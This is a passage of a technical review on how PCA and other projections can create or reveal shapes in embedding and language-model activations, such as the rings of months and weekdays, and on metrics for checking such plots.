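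Diaconis and colleagues trace the discovery of this effect to Kendall's 1970 work on putting archaeological finds in order. Psychologists call it the Guttman effect. Ecologists see it when they compare the species at different sites. In one Belgian survey, the sites formed a horseshoe that closely followed altitude. In all of these cases the order along the curve is real, but the bend and any apparent similarity between the two ends come from how distance levels off.

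### Phantom oscillations

Maxwell Shinn (2023) named "phantom oscillations", waves that appear in principal components even though nothing in the data oscillates. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on his paper, concludes that PCA optimises particular statistics, which may not match the most intuitive explanation. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) lists three sources that Shinn identified: noise, smooth change along a continuum such as time or space, and small misalignments between observations. The typical sign is that each component has its own frequency, and the slower waves explain more variance.

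Misalignment works differently from the random walk. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the example of brain cells that all respond with the same bump of activity, z(t), but that researchers recorded in different sessions, where the response started slightly earlier or later. If cell i has strength aᵢ and a time shift τᵢ, its activity is

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

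There is only one signal, z, but shifting it in time adds a second pattern, its rate of change z′. A finer approximation adds a third, z″. For a bell-shaped bump, z has one peak, z′ has a peak and a trough, and z″ has two peaks with a trough between them, so the components look like waves of increasing frequency. If the bump has a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds and the shifts have one of 30, the second pattern has about 4.5% of the first one's sum of squares, which is easily enough to make it PC2 in clean data.

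A language model computes all the coordinates of a vector at once, so this can't happen within a single text, but it can happen when an analyst lines up many texts by token position. Suppose the output of a probe for surprise rises briefly once in each of 100 stories, and the surprising event comes a few tokens earlier in some stories than in others. PCA of the 100 traces would then yield several components, even though every story contains the same single response.

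Kitouni and colleagues trained small networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. In the first three principal components, the learned vectors for the neutron numbers formed a helix, and the researchers considered whether it was an artifact. One of their arguments against this is that the network still predicted well when they kept only a few components. That isn't decisive, because the leading components of any smoothly ordered data preserve the order, and binding energy, one of the predicted properties, rises mainly with the number of particles. Their observation that even and odd proton numbers separate is stronger evidence, since smooth change can't separate neighbouring numbers in this way. They also fitted a helix to the vectors and altered it. Lengthening it shifted the energy predictions by a constant, and widening it sharpened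 the arcs in those predictions. The network's output therefore depends on the vectors' positions along these axes, whatever the reason the vectors form a helix.

### Why months form a circle

For the months, the circle is in the learned vectors before anyone plots them. Karkada and colleagues derive it from how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear within the same short stretch of text. Their measure of association is

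Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry of M is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they occur together three times as often as that. Simple word embedding models such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce M.

Now suppose that for months M depends only on the interval, so that January and February are as strongly associated as November and December. Write C(g) for the association at an interval of g months. Each row of the 12 × 12 table is then the previous row moved along by one place. Give month j the value cos(2πkj/12) and multiply this list by the table. For month i the result is

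Σ_g C(g) cos(2πk(i + g)/12) = [Σ_g C(g) cos(2πkg/12)] × cos(2πki/12)

where g runs over the twelve possible shifts. Expanding the cosine on the left also produces sine terms, but they cancel because a shift forwards and the same shift backwards have the same C. The list has come back multiplied by a number, so it is an eigenvector, and the number in square brackets is its eigenvalue λₖ. The matching sine list has the same eigenvalue. Together they place the months at equal angles around a circle of radius √(λₖ/6).

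If C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with every month of separation, then λ₁ is 1.98 and λ₂ is 0.98. PC1 and PC2 trace a circle once a year, and PC3 and PC4 trace a smaller circle twice a year. A plot of the first three components therefore shows a ring that rises and falls twice, like the edge of a Pringles crisp.

| Data | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | Shape in PC1 and PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long random walk | 60.8% | 15.2% | 6.8% | Parabola |
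| Long random walk that returns to its start | 30.4% | 30.4% | 7.6% | Circle |
| Twelve months, with C halving each month | 21.9% | 21.9% | 10.9% | Circle |
| Twelve equidistant points | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | None in particular |

A random walk that ends where it began (second row) also becomes a circle, because the distance between two of its points depends only on how far apart they are around the loop. A ring is therefore evidence that the data have a cyclic order, but not that a model handles angles.

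Years have a beginning and an end, so in the theory their vectors form an open curve whose components are waves with non-integer frequencies. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this for the years 1700 to 2020 in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Phantom oscillations also produce slow waves with high variance followed by faster waves with lower variance, so this pattern can't be used to tell whether a curve is an artifact. The vectors do become less similar as the interval between years grows, and PCA necessarily describes such a fall-off in waves. The "ripples" in curves such as the character-count helix appear when each point is close to its neighbours and about equally far from all the other points.

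The departures from the ideal shape also come from text. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss. "May" falls out of place in the simple embeddings because it is also a verb, so the team left it out when fitting the axes. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, "May" took its proper place once the prompt made clear that it was a month. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar vectors.

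The theory is only approximate for real data. It assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but in the Wikipedia data about half are negative. The predictions therefore usually get the overall size of the waves wrong, though they match the frequencies and relative sizes.

### Removing the months' co-occurrences

The circle does not come only from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues simulated removing those sentences by setting M to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only by chance, and left the rest of the 25,000-word table unchanged. The resulting 1,000-dimensional vectors still placed the months in a circle in the correct order, and their dot products came close to the deleted associations.

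The missing information comes from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". The vectors have 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, so they can't reproduce every entry of the table. They capture its broad patterns, including the time of year. About a hundred zeros among more than 600 million entries barely affect such a pattern.

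In a second test, the team used only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without any direct links between months, and the months still formed a circle. When the team replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. This comparison is less convincing than the first test, which used the full vocabulary and so required no selection of words. Here the team picked the seasonal words by a score that uses the months' own vectors and their calendar order, which built part of the circle into the selection.

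### From circles to chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the derivation to other symmetries. A symmetry here is a way of exchanging words that leaves the table M unchanged. For months, it is replacing each month with the next. The paper proves that the symmetry determines which waves make up the vectors, and that the text determines only how large each wave is.

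The team again used the months as a check, this time with just 17 million words of Wikipedia. The first four components matched the predicted positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels. Unlike for a path through layers, shuffling is a fair test here because nothing in how the team collected the months' vectors puts neighbouring months close together.

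Storan and colleagues apply the theory to a new case, music. There are 24 major and minor chords, and two operations turn one chord into another: transposition, which moves all the notes up or down together, and inversion, which mirrors the notes and swaps major and minor. They counted how often each pair of chords occurs close together in 371 Bach chorales. Averaging the entries that the symmetry treats as equal reduced the table from 300 independent numbers to 19 and still explained 82% of its variance. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near that figure. The theory predicts two interleaved rings, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The leading plane showed these rings in the order of the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the prediction. The rings also appeared in a small transformer trained on chord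 sequences, with a similarity of 0.91.

The third case concerns a language model directly. Earlier work by Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that large models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts a sphere in the first three dimensions, then finer patterns in the next five and the next seven. These patterns are spherical harmonics, the equivalent for a sphere of waves on a circle. In Mistral Large 2, components 1 to 4 mostly held the sphere and a direction that separates stars from constellations. The next four mostly held the first set of finer patterns. Five of the seven models that Storan and colleagues examined had this order.

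To connect the sphere to text, the team looked for it in astronomy books. They had found no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky in 17 million words of Wikipedia. Four of 24 books passed a test for this relation, and embeddings from those four gave a rough sphere, with an average similarity of 0.55 to the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. This result is weakened by the selection, because the team kept only books in which co-occurrence already matched positions in the sky. About one book in 24 would pass such a test by chance, so four passes are suggestive but not conclusive.

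The finer patterns in the language model are also weaker evidence of a textual origin than they seem. They arise whenever similarity depends smoothly on the angle, whether the model learned this dependence from co-occurrence or from tables of coordinates. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems are about word embeddings and that applying them to activations requires an empirical assumption.

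### Made by the plot, inherited from text, or used by the model

When PCA plots a random walk as a parabola, the steady progress and the turn come from the axes PCA chose, not from anything the walk did. The circle of months comes from text. Word embeddings learn it just from counts of how often words appear together, without performing any task that needs a calendar, so finding the same circle in a language model is not evidence that the model calculates with it.

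Kitouni and colleagues describe a network that uses the shape seen in its plot to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Its vectors for the numbers form a circle in the first two components. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4. The direction of the average therefore depends only on the sum. To show that the network works this way, researchers fed it points from all over the plane and recorded its answers. The plane divided into wedges, one for each answer, and the network's answer for two numbers was the label of the wedge that contained their average.

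A model may acquire a circle from text and then come to rely on it, and Karkada and colleagues expect models to use such shapes. Testing whether a model relies on the circle of months requires intervening on its activations, as it does for the ring of weekdays.

### Triangles and tetrahedra

Categories without any order have led to a dispute about simplices. A simplex extends the triangle, with three corners, and the tetrahedron, with four, to any number of corners. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch, 2025) claims that models represent the members of a category, such as mammal, bird and fish, as the corners of a simplex. It also claims that the step from a broad concept to a narrower one, such as from animal to mammal, is perpendicular to the vector of the broad one. Karkada and colleagues list this geometry among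 the things their theory doesn't explain.

Critics objected that random sets of words give similar shapes, and elementary geometry supports the objection. Any three points that are not on a line form a triangle, and any four that are not in a plane form a tetrahedron. In a model's activation space, thousands of points can likewise form a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of these shapes. Unrelated vectors of similar length tend to be nearly equidistant in that space, so the simplex they form is close to regular.

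The right angles can arise just as easily. Suppose six words have vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. Let the broad category be the mean of all six, a = (1/6, …, 1/6), and the narrower category be the mean of any two, such as b = (½, ½, 0, 0, 0, 0). Then a·b and a·a are both 1/6, so a·(b − a) = 0, and the step from the broad category to the narrow one is perpendicular to the broad category's vector. The same holds for any choice of words and any group size. Real word vectors are only roughly perpendicular, but whitening them, so that they vary equally in all directions, brings them closer to this case.

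The example shows that neither the simplex nor the right angle distinguishes real categories from random sets, so a picture of either needs random groups of words of the same sizes beside it. It doesn't show that real categories are random sets. Words left out of the averages do distinguish the two. If the vectors for animals really share a direction, an animal not used to compute that direction should still lie well along it, and a randomly chosen word should not. In the example, by contrast, a seventh word perpendicular to the rest has a dot product of zero with a, whether or not it belongs to the category.

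## Is the ring of weekdays really a ring?

In several language models, the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a loop, and moving an activation vector from one day's position to another's changes the model's answer. There is less evidence for the line that many plots draw through the days. Only seven points on it come from data, and a study from October 2026 found almost no sign that models use the points between them.

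### Finding the ring

Joshua Engels and four colleagues reported the ring in 2024, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, after finding it with a sparse autoencoder. Each feature in an autoencoder is a single direction and can't cover a circle, so the autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many similar features. The team therefore grouped the features by cosine similarity, rebuilt GPT-2's vectors from one group at a time, and ran PCA on each result. In one of 1,000 groups, the vectors for the days of the week formed a ring.

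The ring was in PC2 and PC3. PC1 measured how strongly the group of features responded, and stronger responses lay farther from the centre of the ring. The shape is therefore more like a cone, and the published picture shows it from one end. The team picked the components that showed the circle most clearly, but this choice alone is unlikely to have produced the calendar order, because seven labelled points can go round a circle in 360 orders, counting mirror images as one, and only one of these is the calendar order.

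Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the ring in sums such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 got only eight right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the ring without being able to do these sums.

For the two larger models, the team took the vectors at the weekday token, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a linear map that sends day k to the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) on a circle. They then moved a vector to another day's point, replaced its components outside the circle's plane with their averages over all prompts, and let the model continue. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about the other day, so two coordinates are nearly enough to specify the day for the model. The effect faded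 around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

The plane from the sparse autoencoder also worked, although the team found it without fitting a circle to the days. In layer 8 of Mistral, interventions in that plane put the new answer's score 2.01 points ahead of the old one's on average, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted with labels. When the team used each plane in layer 6 without refitting it, the autoencoder's plane gave a lead of 2.32 points and the plane fitted with labels gave none.

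They also moved the vector all over the disc, from the centre to twice the ring's radius, and recorded which day scored highest. The top-scoring day depended on the angle. That result doesn't show whether the angle is a continuous quantity, because a model that treated every point as the nearest day would produce the same picture.

Engels and colleagues observed that the days sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, the early phrase lay slightly towards Sunday and the late phrase slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the ring can represent continuous time.

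### A curve through seven averages

The ring in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) shows the day the model is about to give as its answer, whereas Engels and colleagues had plotted the day in the question. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and took the vector at the last token before the answer, in layer 28 of 32. They grouped the 49 vectors by the correct answer, so the centroid for Friday averages the vectors from seven questions, each naming a different starting day.

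The team reduced the vectors to 64 principal components. This should lose nothing for weekdays, since 49 centred vectors span at most 48 dimensions. They then fitted a closed cubic spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces, that passes through all seven centroids.

Seven centroids determine only seven points of a curve. Suppose they are the corners of a regular heptagon, each 1 unit from the centre. A circle through them stays 1 unit from the centre, while the heptagon's straight edges come within 0.90. Both shapes pass through all seven centroids, so the fitting method determines the route between two days. Averaging has also removed the scatter within each day, which might have shown whether any vectors lie along that route. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the company's summary of the work, describes the data as seven clusters in a circle and the curve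 as a path fitted to them.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each answer day, they averaged the probabilities of the seven day names and of everything else combined. They compared two such lists, p and q, by the Hellinger distance:

distance = √(Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² / 2)

The outputs also formed a loop, because the model gives some probability to the days on either side of its answer. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.89 when the team used straight-line distances between the activation vectors. A high correlation is expected for any two loops that pass through the same seven days in the same order at fairly even intervals.

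### Steering round or straight across

The steering experiment moved the model's vector from one day's centroid to another's in 50 steps, once along the fitted curve and once in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight routes, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, words that aren't days sometimes received more probability than any single day. The accumulated distance from the curve of normal outputs averaged 0.34 for the curved routes and 0.93 for the straight ones.

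The team also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and had an optimiser search for activation vectors that would produce it. The search started from a straight line but ended closer to the fitted activation curve, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

These results show that the middle of the ring is a poor route from one day to another, but they are weaker evidence about the stretches between neighbouring days. The team fitted the curve to pass through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, so following it would produce those days in order even if the points between them meant nothing. A path along the heptagon's straight edges would also pass through these centroids, and comparing it with the curve would show whether the curvature matters. The reverse test has the same limitation, since its target outputs also pass through Tuesday and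 Wednesday.

The two routes also differed in how much of the prompt's vector the team changed. On the curved route, they changed only the 64 components and kept the rest. On the straight route, they replaced the whole vector, which may account for some of the unnatural outputs.

### Does the model calculate with the ring?

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The model has a circle of months, but it doesn't do the addition by moving halfway round it.

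According to Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the model does this addition in layer 18. It represents a number by several remainders, each as a position on its own circle. For 8 + 6, the circle with a period of 2 gives 0, and the circles with periods of 5 and 10 each give 4. Those results fit 4, 14, 24 and so on. A circle with a period of 100 narrows the choice, though its positions are less precise. None of these periods is 7 or 12, and many of the same neurons fire in similar patterns for plain sums, weekdays and months.

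To test whether the model relies on these circles, the team moved the vector along all of them at once, and the predicted month changed. They had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". Goodfire also says the circles are not artifacts of dimensionality reduction, but it is referring to these number circles, not the ring of days or months.

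Engels and colleagues wrote that models use the circles of days and months to solve these sums, but their interventions fit the base-10 account equally well. Moving the vector for August to the place for March makes the model start from 3 instead of 8, which changes the answer. The experiment shows that the model reads the starting day or month from its place on the ring, but the addition may happen elsewhere. Mistral could still work differently, since Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama.

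### Steps instead of a smooth turn

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Diksha Gupta, Rieke Fruengel and Stefan Heimersheim directly tested the parts of the ring between the days. They use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the idea that every point on a fitted curve represents a meaningful value. If the assumption holds for weekdays, some texts should produce vectors that lie between the days, and those vectors should affect the model as intermediate values would.

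They fitted the same kind of closed spline as Wurgaft and colleagues, but to the weekday token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Then they moved the vector round the curve in equal increments in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect at the final full stop. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, so a full turn produced seven steps. The contrast grew from layer to layer. When they steered in layer 28, the response was much smoother.

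Next, they measured sensitivity, which is how far the vector in layer 28 moves after a tiny change in layer 2, on a grid covering the disc at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and each low-sensitivity region stretched inwards and outwards like the spoke of a wheel, which gave the paper its title. Earlier studies had found that vectors from real text tend to lie in such regions, so the team took the spokes as a sign of seven separate states.

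The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The map of seven spokes in Llama therefore shows a difference of only about 12%. The evidence is much stronger for changes along the ring, but it is weak in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what causes the low-sensitivity regions, or how reliably those regions mark the vectors that real text produces.

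The steps might appear only because a model has seven separate words for the days. To check this, the team removed the day names from the output before measuring the change. The effect shrank, but the seven peaks remained. They also repeated the experiment with Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions. Steering the weekday token in layer 2 again produced steps, while steering the answer position in layer 28 produced a smooth change, so the type of prompt doesn't explain the difference.

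Late steering may look smooth because of how a model turns scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose only two answers matter and the first answer's lead in score falls in equal steps from 4 to 2, 0, −2 and −4. Its probability then falls from 98% to 88%, 50%, 12% and 2%. The same gradual shift would happen between any two words, related or not. Only a few layers remain after layer 28, so the scores there probably follow the vector fairly directly. After layer 2, the model has many more layers in which it can move an intermediate vector towards one day or the other.

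The steps alone don't prove that intermediate positions are meaningless. A sentence about a missed train needs only the day, so later layers could discard finer information about time even if the vector contained it. The team therefore also looked for texts that produce vectors between the days.

### Time of day

Engels and colleagues saw a shift for "very early" and "very late", which suggested that time of day might fill the gaps. Gupta and colleagues used prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and all seven days, and took the vector at the weekday token.

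PC1 tracked clock time almost exclusively and explained 19.5% of the variance. The ring of days lay in PC2 and PC3, which explained 13.5% and 11.5% of the variance. A flat plot of the first two components would therefore have shown the ring edge-on. In three dimensions, the points roughly form a stack of rings, with the hours running up the stack at 88° to the plane of the days.

If the ring measured time continuously, each day would take up about 51°, or 2.1° per hour, and the hours from early morning to late evening would fill most of the gap between two days. Early and late hours shifted the vectors in the expected directions, but by 6.3° at most. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size to those from the hours.

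The plot by Engels and colleagues could not have shown this, because they projected the "early" and "late" phrases onto axes fitted to the day names alone. Those axes leave out any direction in which time varies but the days don't. In Gupta and colleagues' data, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

A steering test supports the same conclusion. It used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour the model would predict. Moving the weekday vector halfway to the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move along the direction separating early from late phrases, after removing any part along the ring, changed it by 1.8 hours when the move was towards early and 1.1 hours when it was towards late. The model clearly uses the time of day to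 predict the hour, but it doesn't get the time of day from the vector's position between two days.

### Doubt between two days

The gaps between weekdays might also represent uncertainty about the day. In the transformers trained on artificial processes, activations reflected the probability of each hidden state. If weekdays were represented the same way, assigning equal probability to two days would put the vector midway between them. For days two apart, such as Monday and Wednesday, the midpoint would be in the direction of Tuesday, at 0.62 of the ring's radius.

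Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly each sentence favoured one day. They took the vectors at the full stop in layer 28. The vectors stayed in two groups, one near each candidate day's spoke. As the sentences became more balanced, the vectors moved inwards along the spokes instead of round the ring. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the radius. Averaging the vectors for each kind of sentence would have given a point in the gap between the two groups.

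A flight that "usually" leaves on Monday has a variable schedule, which isn't quite the same as doubt about one departure. This objection is less serious because the pattern also appeared with "perhaps", odds and percentages. A bigger weakness is that the dispute is about the gaps between neighbouring days, and in these other versions the groups for those days were too close together to separate cleanly.

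### Weekdays in web text

For the last test, the team collected 49,678 excerpts of ordinary writing from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and projected the other 32,799 onto it, again using representations from layer 28.

The vectors for any one day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days, so they spread well into the gaps. This would support a continuous ring if the scatter ran around the ring, but it may run in other directions. The words before the weekday might shift the vectors for all seven days by the same amount, for example because the text is a news report.

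To separate these effects, the team replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other six days, which gave seven vectors with the same context for each excerpt. They then subtracted the mean of the seven from each vector. This removes any shift that all the days share but would leave a rotation round the centre visible. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, and seven separate clusters appeared. The shared shift accounted for roughly seven-eighths of the variance in the original scatter.

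This is good evidence that context rarely moves a named day towards its neighbour. But the excerpts all ended in the name of a day, so they don't show whether "weekend" might lie between Saturday and Sunday, or "midnight" between two days.

### Comparing the accounts

| Study | Where the vectors came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | The day named in a sum, early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Moving a vector to another day's place changed the answer |
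| Wurgaft and colleagues | The last token before the answer, layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering along the curve changed the answer smoothly and in order |
| Feucht and colleagues | Sums about months and other cyclic concepts in Llama 3.1 8B | The model added in base 10 |
| Gupta and colleagues, steering | The day named in a plain sentence, layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B | The output changed in seven steps |
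| Gupta and colleagues, web text | The day at the end of an excerpt, layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B | Seven clusters appeared after the team removed the shared shift |

The measurements hardly conflict. Gupta and colleagues reproduced both the smooth response in layer 28 and the small shifts for early and late times, and they don't claim that the circular arrangement is spurious. For every curve they fitted, they checked that the shortest closed route through the seven weekday centroids visits the days in calendar order. They measured this route in the full activation space, so the order doesn't depend on any projection. Text statistics can explain the order, as they do for months.

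The studies disagree about what the curve represents. Wurgaft and colleagues describe it as a core object in the model's representation, but their steering method works whether or not it is one, as long as the route passes near the days in order. On present evidence, seven places in a circular order describe the weekdays better than a continuous ring does. Engels, his co-author Eric Michaud, and Thomas Fel, a co-author of the manifold steering paper, commented on a draft of *Spokes, not a Ring*, though the acknowledgement doesn't show whether they agree with it.

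Weekdays may also be an unusually hard case for the continuous view because the concept has only seven values. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether vectors for something that varies continuously, such as colour, would fill the curve between the measured points.

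## How can a structure seen in a plot be tested?

The easiest check on a plot is to compare its distances with those in the full space. This catches projection errors, but even random points pass perfectly if they lie in three dimensions. Repeating the analysis on new texts and on shuffled data shows whether chance could have produced the shape. To show that the model uses the structure, researchers must change its activations while it runs.

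### Comparing distances and neighbours

For the five points P = (0, 0), Q = (5, 6), R = (3, 0), S = (8, 0) and T = (9, 0), PC1 is the first coordinate and explains 65% of the variance. A plot of PC1 puts the points on a line in the order P, R, Q, S, T. With so few points, one can print the true distances beside the plotted ones.

| Pair | PQ | PR | PS | PT | QR | QS | QT | RS | RT | ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
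| True distance | 7.8 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Distance in the plot | 5 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Q appears in the middle of the group, but it is really more than 6 away from every other point.

A Shepard diagram shows the same comparison for larger datasets. It has one dot per pair of points, with the true distance on the horizontal axis and the plotted distance on the vertical axis. An orthogonal projection puts every dot on or below the diagonal, and in this example the four pairs that include Q fall below it. The rank correlation between the true and plotted distances, here 0.68, summarises the diagram in one number.

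Stress measures the size of the errors. If dᵢⱼ is the true distance between points i and j, and pᵢⱼ is the distance in the plot, then

stress = √( Σ (dᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² )

where both sums run over all pairs. It is 0 for a perfect plot and 0.35 here. Stress changes when someone enlarges the plot, so for methods with arbitrary units, such as t-SNE, analysts should first find the scale that minimises it. In the example, enlarging the plot by 17% lowers the stress to 0.32.

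Neighbour overlap ignores the sizes of the distances. For each point, it is the share of the k nearest neighbours in the full space that are also among the k nearest in the plot:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖ(i) ∩ Mₖ(i)| / k

Here Nₖ(i) is the set of true neighbours of point i, and Mₖ(i) is the set of its neighbours in the plot. With k = 2:

| Point | True neighbours | Neighbours in the plot | Overlap |
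|---|---|---|---|
| P | R, Q | R, Q | 1 |
| Q | R, S | R, S | 1 |
| R | P, S | Q, P | ½ |
| S | T, R | T, Q | ½ |
| T | S, R | S, Q | ½ |

The average is 0.7. Random neighbours would give k/(n − 1), which is 0.5 here, so 0.7 is not very impressive. With 1,000 points and k = 10, the chance level would be only about 0.01.

Trustworthiness and continuity also take into account how badly the plot misplaces a neighbour. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close in the plot but not in the data:

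trustworthiness = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r − k)

The sum runs over all false neighbours, and r is the false neighbour's true rank by distance from the point. Continuity uses the same formula for true neighbours that are no longer among the point's k nearest in the plot, with r as their rank in the plot. Both formulas assume that k is less than n/2. In the example, Q is a false neighbour of R, S and T, with true ranks of 4, 3 and 3. These ranks exceed k by 2, 1 and 1, so the trustworthiness is 1 − 4/15, or 0.73. Three true neighbours are lost, each ranked third in the plot, so the continuity is 0.80.

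Such scores are hard to interpret on their own. Van der Hoorn and colleagues ask what a stress of 0.2 means, and whether the k in trustworthiness should match the perplexity of a t-SNE plot. Reporting scores for several values of k, along with the score of a random layout, makes them easier to interpret. All these measures also use the full-space distances as the reference, so if one extreme coordinate dominates those distances, a plot of that coordinate alone will score well.

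### A measure based on angles

The class angular distortion index (CADI), which Gunaratne and colleagues introduced in 2026, checks how groups are arranged around one another. It takes a point i from one class and two points j and k from another, and measures the angle at i between the lines to j and k. If θ is this angle in the data and φ is the angle in the plot, then

CADI = average of (cos θ − cos φ)²

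over all such triples. Suppose Q belongs to one class, and R and S belong to another. In the data, the angle at Q between R and S is 45°, with a cosine of 0.71. In the plot, Q lies between them, so the angle is 180° and the cosine is −1. This triple contributes 2.9, out of a possible 4.

The number of triples grows with the cube of the number of points, but Gunaratne and colleagues found that sampling 40 triples per point is enough. On 19 datasets, CADI consistently gave the worst score to a layout of random positions. Every other cluster measure they tried scored the random layout above a clearly more informative plot at least once. One measure, which relies on centroids, gave the random layout the best score for the nested spheres because the spheres share a centre.

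CADI needs class labels, gives large classes more weight, and does not always detect whether classes are separate. It also needs at least two points in some class, so it can't be computed for the persona and emotion maps if each dot counts as its own class.

### New texts, other autoencoders and other models

To test stability, an analyst can draw a new sample of prompts from the original set, with replacement, then recompute the averages and refit the projection. Each draw should take whole prompts, because tokens from the same text are not independent. Components can change sign or swap places between samples, so it is better to compare the spaces they span. If u₁, u₂, u₃ and v₁, v₂, v₃ are the components from two samples, then

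agreement = (1/3) Σ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all nine pairs. It is 1 for identical spaces and averages 3/4,096, or 0.0007, for random ones in 4,096 dimensions.

Sparse autoencoders need a similar check, because different training runs can find different features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compares five kinds of autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B. The directions of individual features matched poorly across autoencoders, but the autoencoders agreed closely on how their features responded to points on a particular curve. The curve that several features describe together is therefore more reliable than a pattern in one feature, which may be specific to that autoencoder.

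T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found the character-count curve in other models too. The researchers broke 1,000 web documents into lines of up to 150 characters. In each model, they chose the layer where a linear probe best predicted the number of characters since the last line break, then ran PCA on the average vector for each count.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance of the averages in PC1 to PC3 |
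|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The models with high probe scores had smooth curves in the right order, so the curve is not specific to Claude. The best layer varied widely between models, so plotting layer 2 in every model could have missed the clearest curve. Gemma-3-4B had the highest explained variance but the second-lowest probe score, so explained variance does not measure how well a model keeps count.

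T-Tech also found that in Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2, the averages complete one turn in the plane of PC1 and PC2 about every 155 positions, close to the line length of 150. PCA may have produced this match, because it turns smoothly ordered data into waves whose length scales with the length of the sequence. Repeating the fit on counts up to 75 would help to settle this, since the period should fall by about half if it comes from PCA and stay near 155 if it belongs to the model.

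### A permutation test for explained variance

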